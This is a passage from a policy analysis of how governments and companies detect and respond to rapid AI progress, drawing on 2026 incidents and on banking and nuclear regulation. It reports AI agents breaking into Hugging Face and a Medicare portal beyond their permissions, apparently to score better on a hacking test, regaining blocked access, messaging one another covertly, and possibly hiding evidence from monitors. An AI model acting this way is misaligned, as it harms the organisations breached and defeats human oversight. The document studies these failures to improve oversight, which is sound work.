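It is harder to stop companies from gaming these measures. A company that fears regulation may understate how much it has automated, and one that is seeking investors may overstate it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. Companies can easily do either through how they interpret definitions. If a rule applied to work that AI "leads", for example, a company could have someone approve each step and call the work collaboration.

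Cross-checks would make this harder. If a company reported little AI-led research but used most of its research compute to run agents, an inspector could ask about the discrepancy. Outside evaluators also need access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it relied on Anthropic to invite it and to let it publish. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent evaluators permanently inside some companies, and compare them to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

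Some measures would burden companies more than others. Companies already have the accounts to work out compute's share of spending, and they run many of the capability tests. Tracing defects back to AI-written work would take much more effort, and software that records how researchers spend their time would raise privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues would reserve the strongest duties for companies whose models are at or near the frontier in AI research, which would spare most small developers. For the few companies that remain, a monthly report on compute should be a minor expense, but a proper study of how well people oversee 30,000 agents would be a significant one.

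## How quickly institutions noticed and responded in 2026

The nine-month response in the earlier examples was invented, but four episodes from 2026 provide real dates to compare it with. The first was the arrival of an unusually capable model. In the other three, AI agents broke into computer systems without permission.

### Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March, and Anthropic announced the model in April. By May, the UK AI Security Institute had published its findings on the model's cyber capabilities. A US executive order on AI followed in June, about two months after the announcement, though officials may well have acted informally before then.

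Governments had little to detect because Anthropic chose to publicise the model, so the two months measure only how long they took to react to one announcement. Amodei estimated a much longer lag, with the first government actions coming at least a year behind the technology. The length of the delay therefore depends largely on the date from which it is counted.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

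Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into its systems, apparently to get a better result. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. The company didn't know at the time whose agents they were. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

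OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had noticed the attack within days. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reconstructs OpenAI's side in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk the company gave in August. On July 19 OpenAI identified an attack on its own network and began to investigate. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that had turned up in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruders had used them, and that was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21.

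OpenAI also had an earlier warning. In Willison's timeline, agents first gained unauthorised internet access on May 26. OpenAI stepped in more than five weeks later, on July 4, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. It closed off the access and told the maker of the affected software about the flaw. By July 8 agents had found a new way to exchange messages, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

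Officials could have learned something from the July 4 episode, but only a very short reporting deadline would have helped. If the states' deadlines had applied even though nobody was hurt, New York's 72 hours would have run out on July 7, four days before the attack began, and California's 15 days on July 19, by which time the attack was over.

On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report on the break-in, and METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis, Fortune (2026) reported. By September 11 Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in, according to Axios. That was about two months after the break-in and seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in it.

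### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the fullest record, because a minister released almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events. On June 18, US time (early on June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

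Nobody noticed the Medicare incident for weeks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12. On September 10, at least four weeks later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

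Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15. The agency reported it that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the original email. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public on September 24, Australian time, in remarks covered by SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

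A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on October 6. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said it had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and accepted that this was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, it promised mandatory incident reporting and an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties, and it plans to introduce a bill for both in 2027. The government has published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders can't check what the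 review concluded about the delays.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that after the Hugging Face attack the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody outside the company has the transcripts to repeat the search.

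### Where the time went

The times in brackets run from the start of each event.

| Event | Developer knew | Government told | Public told | Inquiry or order | Longest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April | Before the announcement | By May | April | June (about 2 months) | Official decision |
| Hugging Face, July 11 | July 20 (9 days) | By July 16 (5 days) | July 16 (5 days) | By September 11 (2 months) | Opening an official inquiry |
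| Medicare portal, June 18 | By August 12 (8 weeks) | September 10 (12 weeks) | September 24 (14 weeks) | October 6 (16 weeks) | Detection by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | By July 30 (up to 4 months) | Unclear | July 30 (up to 4 months) | Unclear | Detection or disclosure |

The invented example allowed two months for detection. Hugging Face needed far less time than that, while the intrusion at Medicare took longer to detect. Hugging Face was watching its own systems closely, partly with AI, and caught the intruders itself. Services Australia had a security centre that operated around the clock, but it learned of the intrusion from the intruder's owner.

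Officials responded fairly quickly once they knew about the Medicare breach. Services Australia was already fixing the portal on September 14, four days after OpenAI's email arrived, and the parliamentary hearing took place less than four weeks after the email. The hearing came 16 weeks after the breach, and 12 of those weeks had passed before OpenAI wrote to anyone in the government.

Changing the law will take much longer. If Australia introduces its bill in January 2027 and the bill comes into force in just under a year, as California's SB 53 did, the new duties would start about 18 months after the breach that prompted them. If capability doubled every four months, models would by then be more than 20 times as capable as the one that entered the portal.

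### Learning from survivable incidents

These events can be read as iterative regulation working as intended. The harm was small enough to repair, and it led people to look for other incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a wider review. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It said it was spending over $500,000 a day on the search.

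Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had also changed how it worked, and now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. Kwon said this had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, in the week before the hearing. The equivalent delay in the Medicare case was 12 weeks if the 48 hours ran from the hack itself, or at least four weeks if they ran from its discovery. Either way it is a large improvement, but the evidence is one incident, described by the company while it was apologising to a parliament.

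Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the Australian review recommends officials consider "time-bound" reporting and explore ways to encourage companies to report near misses. A duty to report near misses could have covered the July 4 episode at OpenAI. The government is also considering whether to make companies respond to updated rules as the technology changes, which would put the iterative approach into law.

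Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the Hugging Face attack was one of three causes of a broader shift in American public opinion. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he argues that it alarmed experts because the agents had organised themselves and concealed what they were doing. Within about two months of the attack, the heads of several rival AI companies were calling for slower development.

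### Relying on companies to notice and tell

On a less comfortable reading, companies decided what governments learned and when. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify anyone. Fortune (2026) reported that in September OpenAI was still drafting a framework for reporting such incidents, and some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough.

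Companies also influenced what outsiders could investigate. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack but limited them to the events of July 7 to 13. The agents had been leaving one another messages since May, so the investigators could not examine the weeks in which OpenAI might have stopped the problem early. The limited period was probably enough to explain the attack itself, but much less useful for judging how well OpenAI's monitoring had worked.

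The Hugging Face attack is a partial exception, since the company detected and disclosed it without OpenAI's help. But officials couldn't learn from the disclosure which developer had lost control of its agents. They had to wait for OpenAI to work that out, which it did partly by accident.

For regulators, this second reading deserves more weight, because the fast improvements happened inside companies and followed incidents that were already known. The record is therefore stronger evidence that people can learn from early harms than that regulators can foresee danger. The learning also depended on the harm being mild, since a 12-week delay does little damage when an agent has only read health statistics.

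Four cases cannot establish a usual response time. They aren't independent, because the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to the Medicare breach and prompted a search at Anthropic. The table also includes only incidents that somebody found and disclosed. Those that stay hidden longer are less likely to be included, so the lags shown may be shorter than is typical. OpenAI's review covers its agents' tests as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. If a break-in from that month had come to light around the October hearing, it would have gone unnoticed for about eleven months.

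## Standing technical capacity in government

Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear of OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach for nine days. A better-prepared government would have avoided most of that delay, but it would have avoided the 12 weeks before the email only if it had its own way of seeing what was happening inside the company.

Standing technical capacity can help with both delays. It is the staff, access, tools and procedures that a government keeps ready to assess AI systems at short notice. The planners would call this a hedging action. It costs money every year and is useful only if progress is faster or less visible than expected.

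### How much time it saves

The nine-month response in the earlier examples consisted of two months for detection, four for the decision and three for implementation. Suppose a permanent team cuts detection to two weeks because it already has working tests and access to the models. It also cuts the decision to two months because ministers don't have to find experts and wait for them to agree on a method. Implementation still takes three months because companies have to change what they do. The response now takes five and a half months.

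| Doubling time | Warning from a signpost three doublings out | 9-month response | 5.5-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 3 months early | 6.5 months early |
| 3 months | 9 months | Just in time | 3.5 months early |
| 2 months | 6 months | 3 months late | Half a month early |
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months late | 2.5 months late |

The savings are guesses, but expertise can save at most the six months that officials spend detecting and deciding. If capability doubled every month, even a team that did both instantly would have no margin left after implementation.

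A faster response also makes a late alarm more useful. In the accelerating example, progress went from twice to ten times its original speed in about seven and a half months. A response that began at the doubling and took five and a half months would finish two months before the tenfold speedup, instead of six weeks after it. If officials first spent three months confirming that the doubling would last, they would finish about a month too late.

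### What a government has to keep ready

The most important part of standing capacity is a staff who already know how to test advanced models and whose managers can move them to a new problem within days. The US National Transportation Safety Board similarly keeps investigators on call for the next crash. A government that starts recruiting after a warning will spend much of the time it has to respond on interviews and security checks. It can also keep a reserve of outside specialists who already have contracts and clearance, which is cheaper than employing enough permanent staff for the busiest month.

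Government technical staff need access to models, and negotiating it can take weeks even when a company volunteers. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators on September 12, 2026, and the company announced the first arrangement almost five weeks later, on October 15. Officials with a two-week target for detection would have to settle the terms beforehand, including which internal models they can test, how soon after training, and whether they get a version without safeguards. They also need the right to see logs and talk to company staff.

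Government testers also need secure computers, because having a dangerous model stolen would be worse than testing it late. Attackers do target evaluators. METR, which evaluates AI models, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Testers can avoid holding the model by working on the developer's machines, but then the developer may see what they are looking for.

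AI capability tests go out of date faster than computers do, and METR's time-horizon tasks already have. A standing team therefore has to build harder tests while the current ones still work.

Communication is much easier to fix. A developer that finds its agents in a government system should have the number of a duty officer who can reach both the security agency and the AI testers. Australia had both kinds of specialist, but OpenAI's message first went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

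Exercises can reveal faults like this before a real incident. Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans for loss of control, sudden job losses and geopolitical instability, and to run war games of an intelligence explosion. A simpler drill would be to send a false report late on a Friday and time how long it takes to reach someone who can test the model. This could give an AI institute a rough measure of its response time within a week, whereas the Thames planners took years to find out how slow their response was.

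Officials will also need AI tools, since nobody can read the records of 30,000 agents. Chan and colleagues recommend working out how to bring AI into policy work safely, but the best tools come from the companies under review. METR warned in October that AI systems may start covering up evidence of misbehaviour. An official who asks a company's model to search that model's own logs is relying on the system he is supposed to check. It would be better to use a model from a different developer and have people read a random sample of the records it did not flag.

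### Three government institutions

The UK AI Security Institute has the most money and experience for this work. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with a promise of early access to leading models, and changed its name in February 2025. That year it reported funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of over 100. By comparison, OpenAI's search for past incidents involving its agents would cost about $180 million over a year at its rate of more than $500,000 a day, roughly twice the institute's budget.

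The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also began as an AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, with more emphasis on standards, national security and American competitiveness. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, reported more than 125 staff in 2025, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists.

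| Institution | Size | Access to models | Main published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff (2025) | By agreement with developers | Test results and research on advanced models |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million (2024, for its predecessor) | By agreement with developers | Model evaluations, including DeepSeek's in 2025 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff of all kinds (2025) | A legal right, since August 2026, for models that the AI Act covers | The code of practice and guidance on the Act |

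The budgets and headcounts measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three, but the difference in legal access is clearer. The British institute can learn a great deal about a model if the developer cooperates, but it has no statutory power to compel access. The EU can demand access and fine developers that refuse, but the Act's wording is unclear, so this power may not cover every internal model. None of the three has both a large testing staff and an undisputed right to examine a model that the developer hasn't released.

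### Washington's arrangements in 2026

The United States matters most here because most of the leading developers are American. The June executive order on AI did not settle what the federal government should do, and in October the administration was still asking for recommendations.

On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Anthropic describes the provision on outside evaluators as a pledge by the companies, but according to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*,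 Trump only encouraged them to find one. This difference hardly matters while nobody can enforce the accord. The main questions also remain open, according to the CNBC report, including who pays the evaluators, what they may see and whom they report to.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, at its head. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military, but so far it is a panel assigned to write a report. Under its charter, as described in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the panel is to review how the government learns of AI-related breaches and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. It has 120 days, so the report is due around February 1, 2027, if the period began with the announcement.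 Capability that doubles every four months would almost double in that time.

The Force's membership could be useful. It includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management, who could help speed up the slow federal hiring that makes technical teams hard to build. Clayton has run the Securities and Exchange Commission and set up a law firm's cybersecurity practice. But Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he isn't an AI researcher and that the Force won't work as a research laboratory, so someone else will have to do the testing.

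The Force also has two aims that may conflict. Trump wants it to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He argues that being first would help the country deal with the dangers. That may be true of threats from rival states, but the aim of staying ahead gives the Force a reason to discount evidence that an American company should slow down. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely because those roles conflicted.

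The most concrete result so far is another task force, which the Justice Department set up in an October 13 memorandum and announced on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, advise on legislation and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. It focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudulent companies. The task force should help after a crime, but it won't help the government find out what an unreleased model can do.

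### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The accord leaves evaluation to private groups, one of which has had more access to a developer than most officials probably have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR staff have desks, company hardware and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, though it may share such details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the six apart from its other staff, including those who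 work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can remove passages in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing the removed text. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

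METR has published several relevant reports since October, but its list of updates credits none of them to the embedded team. It reviewed one section of the August risk report on October 20 and another on November 5. Its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled also appeared on November 5. However, in the statement ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said this work began earlier and was separate. There is therefore little public evidence for judging the embedded arrangement.

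The November assessment shows what access can add to expertise. Zvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both are among the best-informed outsiders in the field. The evidence that contradicted their expectations included three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reports. A government institute with excellent staff but no internal access would probably have made the same mistake.

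The assessment also shows how much a company can limit what others learn. Its terms allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The embedded team's redaction terms are narrower as written. If the team's first major report also omits most of the important evidence, the narrower terms will have made little difference to the public, though officials could still benefit if they were allowed to read the full version.

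METR is funded by donations. In the six months to August it raised commitments of about $71 million, seven times what Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor for 2024, although donors may spread the money over several years. Scripps News reports that AI companies have also given it access and free tokens, and that it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Free tokens seem to be a small breach of the operational condition, and METR could probably afford to buy its own.

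### Nuclear plants and large banks

Chan and colleagues suggest modeling supervisors inside AI companies on nuclear inspectors and on the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Anthropic also compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. They can go anywhere on the site at any time, and they can stay at one plant for at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency similarly keeps resident teams of examiners at large national banks. Both agencies charge the firms they supervise, but the law sets the fees, so a firm can't respond to an unwelcome finding by withholding money.

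Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with banks works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot and see whether the team grows as the models improve. His point about workload is good, but headcount alone doesn't explain the gap, since many nuclear plants have fewer than six inspectors. A nuclear inspector checks a plant that changes slowly against detailed written rules, and can call on specialists at a regional office. METR's team has to work out what to look for in a company that replaces its most important equipment every few months.

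Even a large resident team can miss a major danger. The Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London were building positions that lost the bank over $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio out of reports to its regulator, and that the examiners learned of the problem from the press. Resident examiners still depend on the records they receive, so evaluators embedded at an AI developer should be able to search its systems themselves.

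### How the hedge could fail

Developers are most likely to withdraw voluntary access when officials need it most. In a close race, a developer might fear that evaluators would delay its next model or leak what made it better. If a developer openly ended its agreement, a government could treat that as a warning and a trigger for action. But a developer that answers requests more slowly, or fails to disclose an internal model, gives no clear signal. A legal right of access would be safer, and voluntary agreements are useful mainly while legislatures prepare one.

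Pressure on staff can weaken access without changing its terms. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. The company disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would be more useful if employees also had legal protection for what they said.

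Test saturation is less of a problem for evaluators who have access to a company's internal data and staff. In November, METR used internal data and interviews as well as test scores, so it could draw some conclusions about the pace of progress even though its own time-horizon tasks had reached their limit. But internal data can't entirely replace tests. A company's records may show that a model has greatly sped up its programmers without showing whether the model could help someone make a virus.

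Hiring may be a harder problem. Government salaries can't match an AI company's, let alone its shares, and a tester may be worth much more to a developer after two years at the institute. The British institute has a hundred technical staff, which shows that a government can recruit such people if it pays more than usual and gives them interesting models to work on. Keeping them is harder, particularly during a stall in progress, when a finance ministry will see a team of highly paid testers with nothing alarming to report. Secondments and a reserve of former staff would help make up for departures, provided that nobody assesses a developer they may return to.

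An agency can also come to depend on the firms it assesses. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, and the companies still choose their reviewers. The American mortgage lender Countrywide likewise chose its overseer in 2007, when it switched to a federal regulator that was widely seen as more lenient and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished that regulator. METR contradicted Anthropic in its May review of the company's February risk report, but a developer that dislikes such findings can invite a different reviewer next time. A government could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all large developers.

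Finally, an agency may know about a danger but lack the power to act on it. Neither the UK institute nor CAISI can block a release on its own authority. Their knowledge can still help, because developers often want to fix what evaluators find. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, and METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March. But a company has much less reason to hold back a profitable model than to repair a faulty monitor, so officials need emergency powers or a law to block a release.

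Even regulators with expertise, access and legal authority may not act in time. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had all three, but when the bank failed in 2023, it still had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix them.

### Which jumps it helps with

Standing capacity helps most when progress is smooth but hidden inside a company. In the earlier example, eight months of secret internal use left outsiders only four of their 12 months of warning. Evaluators who saw the model cross the signpost could recover nearly all of the other eight. METR's November assessment is a partial real-world example, but METR had begun receiving the data in mid-August. To give early warning, an evaluator would have to be free to alert officials as soon as it was reasonably confident, months before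 the public report was ready.

Standing technical capacity helps less with a jump in one narrow skill, which no trend predicts. A team with the right test could still discover the jump soon after training and give the government a short warning before release. A few weeks might be enough to repair the most important software, but not to prepare for an engineered virus, so the government would have to keep a model that could help make one from being released or stolen.

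Evaluators in San Francisco can do almost nothing about a jump in capability at a developer they have no agreement with, such as a foreign company or a small firm that has found a cheaper way to train models. If that developer published its model's weights, a standing team could at best test the model quickly and tell others what to defend.

In an intelligence explosion, even a very good team would be too slow if officials waited for its full assessment before deciding anything. If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, a response that took five and a half months would span more than four and a half years of progress at the current rate. The team could spot the change just as quickly, but officials would have to complete their two months of deliberation beforehand and agree on what to do if the team reported it.

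## Rules triggered by events instead of the calendar

Officials can save the most time on a decision by making it before the evidence arrives, which an event-triggered rule lets them do. The rule specifies a regularly measured quantity, a threshold, the step to take when the threshold is crossed, and an official who must justify any decision not to take that step. A review clause, by contrast, sets only the date when officials start deliberating.

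Event-triggered rules differ in how much discretion they leave to officials. An automatic trigger, such as the EU AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, takes effect without a further decision. A review trigger only requires officials to reopen a question, which makes sense when a threshold can show that something has changed but not how to respond.

A rule can also tighten unless someone renews an exemption, so the stricter version applies if officials do nothing. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026, which has not become law, has a similarly strict default. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

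### Prompt corrective action in banking

American bank regulators have worked with triggers since the 1990s. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 report from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that regulators could and should have acted more forcefully in 37 of 72 cases. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would force them to act. Congress created one that year, after the savings and loan crisis, and called it prompt corrective action.

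The system measures capital, roughly what a bank would have left after paying everyone it owes. Capital absorbs losses before they reach the federal fund that insures deposits. The ratios below were in force in 2011 and come from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), and the steps come from the U.S. Code. A bank that misses any one ratio drops to a lower category. The table omits a ratio that covers only the highest-quality capital.

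| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | Main steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | No dividend that would make the bank undercapitalised |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new business |
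| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares, a merger or the dismissal of managers; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | 2% or less (a stricter measure of capital) | A receiver takes over within 90 days, unless regulators justify an alternative |

The law gives regulators some discretion but requires them to justify using it. They can choose an alternative to receivership only if they document why it would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. Their decision expires after 90 days unless they make a new determination. If the bank is still at the lowest level after about a year, they must appoint a receiver unless it meets a strict list of conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.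 When the fund suffers a material loss, the regulator's inspector general must explain why within six months.

The system largely failed to protect the fund in the financial crisis. Between 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the fund money. Their median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent at the 25 banks that failed without first crossing a threshold. After allowing for the banks' earlier condition, GAO estimated that the system reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

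Much of the trouble came from using capital as the indicator. Capital often falls some time after borrowers stop paying, because a bank may not yet have recorded the loss. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less before they failed. The first step alone could take more than half of that time, since a bank generally had 45 days to submit its plan and regulators had 60 more to act on it. Bad loans were an earlier sign of trouble. In the third quarter of 2007, they made up 2.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 0.8 percent at healthy ones. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

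Regulators had seen many of the failures coming. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list in their last two years, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But being on the list didn't oblige anyone to act. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last six months. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, and the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (2011) also found that the reliance on capital had limited the system.

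A comparison of failed banks leaves out any banks the system saved. FDIC officials said that banks often held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, which may have prevented some failures. The record is therefore better evidence against late triggers than against triggers in general. An AI rule that waited for proof that the pace of progress had doubled would also trigger late, as the capital ratios did.

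### Emergencies classified in advance

Nuclear plants make comparable decisions in minutes. Each plant has a set of emergency action levels, which the NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* defines as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers". For example, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, a plant declares an Unusual Event if essential circuits lose power from the outside grid for more than 15 minutes. This is the lowest of four classes, below Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency.

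According to *Emergency Action Levels*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training manual, the shift manager at a nuclear plant has 15 minutes to classify the event and another 15 to notify the state and county. The NRC must be notified within an hour. In a General Emergency, the plant's operator must also recommend whether people nearby should shelter or leave. Local governments have already chosen where to send evacuees.

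AI regulators could borrow several rules from the Nuclear Energy Institute's draft guidance, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*. Some thresholds count only if a condition lasts for a set time, but the manager should declare the emergency as soon as it is clear that the condition will last that long. AI officials could likewise respond to faster progress before it had lasted a full three months. Staff should check a reading against other instruments, and the manager may declare an emergency on judgement when no specific threshold applies. The guidance also advises against thresholds such as "off-scale high", because such a reading may be hard to tell from an instrument failure. METR's result of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is a similar off-scale reading.

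The comparison has limits, because engineers know far more about how reactors fail than about how AI systems fail. Even with that knowledge, the guidance doesn't apply to small modular reactors, which respond more slowly when something goes wrong. AI developers change their designs much more often than reactor builders do, so AI thresholds will need revising more often.

### How early a trigger has to come

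A trigger must sit far enough below the dangerous level for the response to finish in time:

**trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(response time / doubling time)**

The table again assumes that the danger begins when a model can complete 160-hour tasks, and it gives the time horizon at which officials would have to start responding. The nine-month response is the original example, and the five-and-a-half-month response adds a standing technical team. The two-month response assumes monthly measurements, two weeks for officials to confirm the result or justify an exemption, and two weeks for the company to take a step it has already prepared for.

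| Doubling time | 9-month response | 5.5-month response | 2-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 34 hours | 62 hours | 113 hours |
| 2 months | 7 hours | 24 hours | 80 hours |
| 1 month | 19 minutes | 3.5 hours | 40 hours |

If officials can respond faster, they can set the trigger closer to the dangerous level, where crossing it is better evidence of danger. They should assume the shortest plausible doubling time and allow for errors in the tests. If a test might understate a model's horizon by half, they should halve the trigger level. They should also leave a wider margin if progress is accelerating. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 76 percent as long as the one before, the trigger for the nine-month response would fall from 34 hours to about 22.5.

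Six of the nine levels in the table are above the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably. Until someone builds tests with longer tasks, officials who rely on time horizons would have to set the trigger at 16 hours or less and accept more false alarms.

### A trigger for automated research

California has proposed parts of such a rule. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, state recommendations from November 2026 would make companies disclose how much compute they devote to automated research and let officials restrict that research if it posed catastrophic risks. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. But *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the trade site Bureau of AI, criticizes the California and federal proposals for not defining what would trigger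 their emergency shutdown powers.

A complete rule could be based on the share of a company's AI research that AI leads, which Anthropic's index also uses. Outside evaluators would rate a random sample of the company's records every month. For example, legislators could decide that AI should not lead more than 80 percent of the research until outsiders confirm that people can still check the work.

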